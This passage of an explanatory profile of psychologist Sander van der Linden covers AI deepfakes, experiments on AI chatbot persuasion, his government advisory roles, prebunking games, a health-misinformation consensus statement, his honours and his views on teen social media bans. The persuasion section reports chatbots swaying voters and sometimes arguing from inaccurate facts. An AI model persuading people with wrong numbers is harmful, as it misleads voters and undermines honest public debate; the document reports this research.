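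The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* is blunter, arguing that political misinformation is not an AI problem. The researchers behind it had predicted that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation apocalypse, and events in 2024 fit their forecast better than the more alarming ones. It is harder to tell whether voters recognised the fakes, since any list of known deepfakes leaves out those that nobody detected.

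He was no less concerned in his 2026 interview with Falling Walls, where he said that AI had helped bring an "unprecedented volume" of inauthentic and harmful content, and that people are barely better than chance at detecting lies and deepfakes. He gave no figure for the volume, which is a poor measure of how many people see or believe the content. People did better with written headlines on the MIST, whose first participants sorted nearly 16 out of 20 correctly. But GPT-2 wrote the fake headlines, and a current model would surely write better ones.

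### Can AI change people's minds?

His concern about persuasion has much stronger support. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, people held short debates against either a human or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received personal information about the participants. PsyPost reports that GPT-4 with this information was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without the information, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human. In a Guardian report on the study, *AI can be more persuasive than humans in debates, study finds* (Davis, 2025), van der Linden, who had no part in the research, said it reopened the discussion of mass manipulation of public opinion.

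Larger experiments followed. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes one with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. King's College London reports that short conversations with AI also changed people's preferences between candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, more than video advertisements typically do. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports on 18,978 further conversations, in which the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance.

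So AI can persuade people who talk with it. But a real campaign first has to get voters to talk to a chatbot, and they can easily ignore it. They will also hear from the other side, which may have its own chatbots. And one-to-one conversations don't test the main idea behind swarms, that a fake crowd can change what people think is normal.

The experiments raise a different problem for van der Linden's remedy. King's College London notes that AI persuades more through argument and evidence than emotional manipulation, and becomes less persuasive when researchers tell it to avoid factual claims. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford thinks the models' persuasiveness is a good thing, which seems right if they mostly win people over with sound evidence. But Vargiu and Nai warn that the chatbots' facts are not always accurate, especially when they argue for right-wing positions. A lesson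 on emotional language or false dichotomies gives little protection against a calm, well-argued case that depends on a wrong number, because someone has to check the number to find the error.

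## Whom does he advise, and how has he been recognised?

Governments, health bodies and technology companies have all sought van der Linden's advice on misinformation, even though researchers still disagree about how well inoculation works. According to the University of Cambridge, he currently has three advisory roles with the UK government:

- He belongs to the behavioural science expert group for the National Security Risk Assessment. The assessment is a confidential comparison of the gravest threats to the country, such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, and the group advises on how people would behave in them.
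- He belongs to the College of Experts at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a pool of outside specialists whom officials can consult.
- He sits on the Office for National Statistics' Citizen Data Advisory Group, which advises the National Statistician, the UK's most senior official statistician.

He also has roles with the Infodemic Alliance of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Panel on the Information Environment. The WHO uses "infodemic" for the flood of true and false information that comes with an outbreak. The panel is an independent body of scientists that reviews research on threats such as online manipulation.

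These posts show that officials value his opinion, but not how often they follow it. His profile has a long list of clients and audiences, from the Bank of England to WhatsApp, but the list mixes consulting with talks, so it is not much help in judging this either.

He also helps choose the winners of the Spinoza and Stevin Prizes, the highest research awards in the Netherlands, and advises Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. He edited the Journal of Environmental Psychology from 2018 to 2021 and sat on the management board of Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication.

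### Two games made with governments

In 2020 his lab and the UK Cabinet Office launched Go Viral!, with support from the WHO and the United Nations. In the game, which is shorter than Bad News, the player uses emotional language, fake experts and conspiracy theories to spread false stories about the pandemic. It won a silver award in 2021 from the Government Communication Service, the body for communications staff in the same government that helped launch it.

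Cat Park, a game made with the US State Department, is about political misinformation around elections. The player joins a campaign to stop a city from building a park for cats, and learns to spread disinformation. The game won a non-governmental prize, the 2023 Games for Change Award for best civics game.

A government that helps to make such a game has its own interest in what people believe during a pandemic or an election. Teaching players to recognise manipulation techniques reduces this problem, since they can apply the same lesson to official messages. But a government that chooses the examples is unlikely to include its own worst ones. In the United States, work against misinformation became a partisan issue. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which backed Cat Park, closed in December 2024 after Republicans accused it of supporting censorship and Congress didn't renew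 its authority.

### Working with technology companies

It's not entirely clear whether he still works with technology companies. His university profile describes these collaborations as past and calls him a leading critic of the companies' business model, but the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Biography* describes him as regularly advising them.

Researchers who do such work may hesitate to publish a result that a platform dislikes, because it controls the data and advertising space they need. Platforms also have reason to prefer teaching users to recognise manipulation over changing what their algorithms promote, because teaching costs them much less and makes the problem look like a lack of skill among users.

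The main argument for cooperation is scale. Van der Linden told Falling Walls that Google, Twitter and Meta had tested prebunking and that their advertisements and videos had reached hundreds of millions of people. No university could reach that many people alone, or have run the YouTube field test without YouTube. To its credit, the team published that test's slightly disappointing result, so there is no sign that Google suppressed bad news in that case. It would still be better if researchers with no tie to the company could get the same access.

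### How far has inoculation influenced policy?

In the same interview, van der Linden correctly said that inoculation is now in the guidelines for very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the European Union law that requires those platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend inoculation measures that prepare users for misleading stories and manipulation techniques. He also said that the research had informed "real-world legislation", which overstates its influence, because the Act itself doesn't mention inoculation and platforms can choose other ways to reduce the risks.

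He also said that the WHO and the United Nations had adopted some of the lab's games in a campaign, extending their reach to hundreds of millions of people. Reach usually counts everyone who may have seen a campaign, so far fewer people must have finished a game. He put the number of people who had used the games themselves in the millions.

His boldest claim was that prebunking had delayed the invasion of Ukraine. American officials did use something like it in early February 2022, when they publicly described a suspected Russian plan to stage a fake attack as a pretext for war. Russia invaded on 24 February. The warnings may well have made a pretext less believable, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether they changed the date. Governments have also long exposed enemy plans without help from psychologists, so the warnings are at most an example of prebunking, not evidence of the lab's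 influence.

### The consensus statement on health misinformation

His most substantial piece of public advice is probably *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (APA). He chaired the seven-member panel and was lead editor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded the work and helped the APA choose the panel. Two members drafted each section, and van der Linden mediated until all seven agreed on everything. The APA's governing council adopted the recommendations in February 2024, and *American Psychologist* published the statement in October 2025.

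The panel defined misinformation broadly, as van der Linden does elsewhere. Its best argument for including merely misleading claims is a 2021 Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate but implied that the vaccine had killed him, for which there was no evidence at the time. The article was Facebook's most shared story in the first quarter of that year. One estimate suggests that it harmed attitudes to vaccination far more than the false stories that fact-checkers had flagged. A definition limited to false claims would exclude it. The drawback of a broad definition is that somebody has to decide what counts as misleading, the difficulty that the Boston Review reviewer raised about *Foolproof*.

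On the harm that misinformation does, the panel was careful:

- The effects on beliefs are typically very large.
- The effects on attitudes, such as trust in institutions, are modest.
- The effects on what people intend to do are small on average. In one randomised trial, for example, seeing five misleading posts slightly reduced the number of people who would "definitely" take a COVID-19 vaccine.
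- Few studies measure behaviour directly. Across 166 countries from 2000 to 2018, each extra point on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation went with a drop of two percentage points in vaccination. That is a correlation, and countries differ in many other ways.

This is more measured than van der Linden's language in interviews. He told Falling Walls that misinformation "penetrates our memories, beliefs, and behaviors", although the evidence is not equally good for all three.

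The statement makes eight recommendations. Several are about communication: correcting a false claim whenever repeating it, debunking often, using sources the audience trusts, and prebunking, starting when people are young. The panel also wanted researchers and health bodies to work with social media companies, but to demand access to their data. Its last recommendation was for more research funding.

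Most of this is sensible and not very controversial. The recommendation to prebunk deserves a little more caution, because two of the seven members, van der Linden and Roozenbeek, had developed the best-known prebunking games. The panel was unanimous, but the APA and CDC had selected its members, and they acknowledged that experts were divided on how to define misinformation, how many people regularly see it and how to counter it at scale.

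### Books and honours

*Foolproof* (2023), his book for general readers, explains why people believe misinformation and presents inoculation as a remedy. It won the British Psychological Society's book prize for 2023. In 2024 it won Harvard's Goldsmith Book Prize, the APA's William James Book Award and the book prize of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Nature and the Financial Times named it a book of the year. The prizes came at about the same time as the critics' reanalysis of the games.

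He wrote the academic book *The Psychology of Misinformation* (2024) with Roozenbeek, and its publisher, Cambridge University Press, named it a book of the year. He returns to his first subject in *The Psychological Foundations of Climate Solutions*, written with the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and due in 2027.

The table lists the honours that best mark the stages of his career.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
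|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rising Star | Association for Psychological Science |
| 2019 | Sage Early Career Award | Society for Personality and Social Psychology |
| 2019 | Sir James Cameron Medal for the Public Understanding of Risk | Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh |
| 2020 | Frank Prize, for research on fake news | University of Florida |
| 2024 | Vice-Chancellor's Award for Research Impact and Engagement | University of Cambridge |
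| 2025 | Fellowship | Academy of Social Sciences |
| 2026 | President's Award for Distinguished Contributions to Psychological Knowledge | British Psychological Society |

He has published over 200 papers, with more than 50,000 citations, and is among the most cited 1% of social scientists. Citations include those from papers that dispute his findings, so they measure attention to his work rather than agreement with it.

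He was also a finalist in social sciences and humanities for the 2026 Falling Walls Science Breakthrough of the Year, an international prize from a Berlin foundation. That category had ten finalists, according to Stanford University's *Saumitra Jha Selected as Finalist for the Falling Walls Social Science* (2026). The prize went to Jessica Jewell for research on how politics and society limit the speed of energy transitions, as her university, Chalmers, announced in *Research on the political feasibility of energy transitions receives international recognition* (2026).

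### Social media bans for teenagers

Van der Linden opposes banning children from social media. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025, and other countries, including Britain, have debated doing the same. He argues that such bans disempower young people and that there is little evidence they work as intended. He would prefer strict rules that make companies design safer products, and digital education for children. His lab is already taking its inoculation lessons into schools.

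Supporters of a ban have a reasonable reply. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, their best-known advocate, argues that a child who quits social media on their own loses touch with friends, so nobody quits, even if most would be happier without it. A ban gets everyone off at once, which even the best education can't do. There could be little evidence on national bans before a country tried one, so a government that insisted on evidence first would never act.

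Van der Linden's demand for evidence also applies to his own alternative. Most tests of the lab's lessons used adults, and the benefits often faded within weeks. The lessons teach people to recognise manipulation, but many parents worry about lost sleep, bullying and compulsive use. Design rules also need testing, but his case for them is stronger because they would change the product itself and would still protect teenagers who lied about their age to get round a ban.

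### Attacks on disinformation researchers

Van der Linden helps organise the Cambridge Disinformation Summit with Alan Jagolinzer, an accounting professor at Cambridge. In October 2026, the two wrote about the hostility their work attracts in *Beware of anti-woke campaigners' attack playbook*. They described being called the Antichrist, being accused of "killing people" with pro-vaccine messages, and receiving antisemitic slurs. They also said that colleagues elsewhere had lost funding, been refused visas and received death threats.

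They were responding to a news article from the month before, Times Higher Education's *Academia must ‘engage with’ anti-woke research critics* (2026), in which experts urged universities to do more to demonstrate the value of publicly funded research. The article was about campaigners such as Charlotte Gill, who ridicules research projects on X, including one on "queer fish".

Van der Linden and Jagolinzer think that engagement would be reasonable advice if the critics were acting in good faith, but that these critics don't want a genuine debate. They describe the standard tactics as cherry-picking evidence, singling out minorities and coordinating harassment. They also point to politicians, quoting JD Vance's 2021 statement that "professors are the enemy".

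The abuse is real, and nobody owes a reply to a person who sends death threats. To show how common it is, they cite a 2021 Nature survey in which nearly 60% of scientists had experienced harassment. But Nature surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, who probably attract more abuse than most.

The case for engagement also holds if the campaigners are acting in bad faith. Many people who see a mocking post about a research grant have no fixed view of universities, and some will wonder why the public paid for the research. A short, clear explanation is for them, even if the campaigner ignores it. Van der Linden's case for prebunking seems to support this approach.

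Deciding too quickly that a critic is hostile is also risky. Kahan's criticism of the gateway belief model and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's criticism of the games were both serious, and the lab answered them with more data. Neither was related to the harassment that van der Linden and Jagolinzer describe, but a researcher who gets abuse every week may find it harder to tell serious criticism from harassment.
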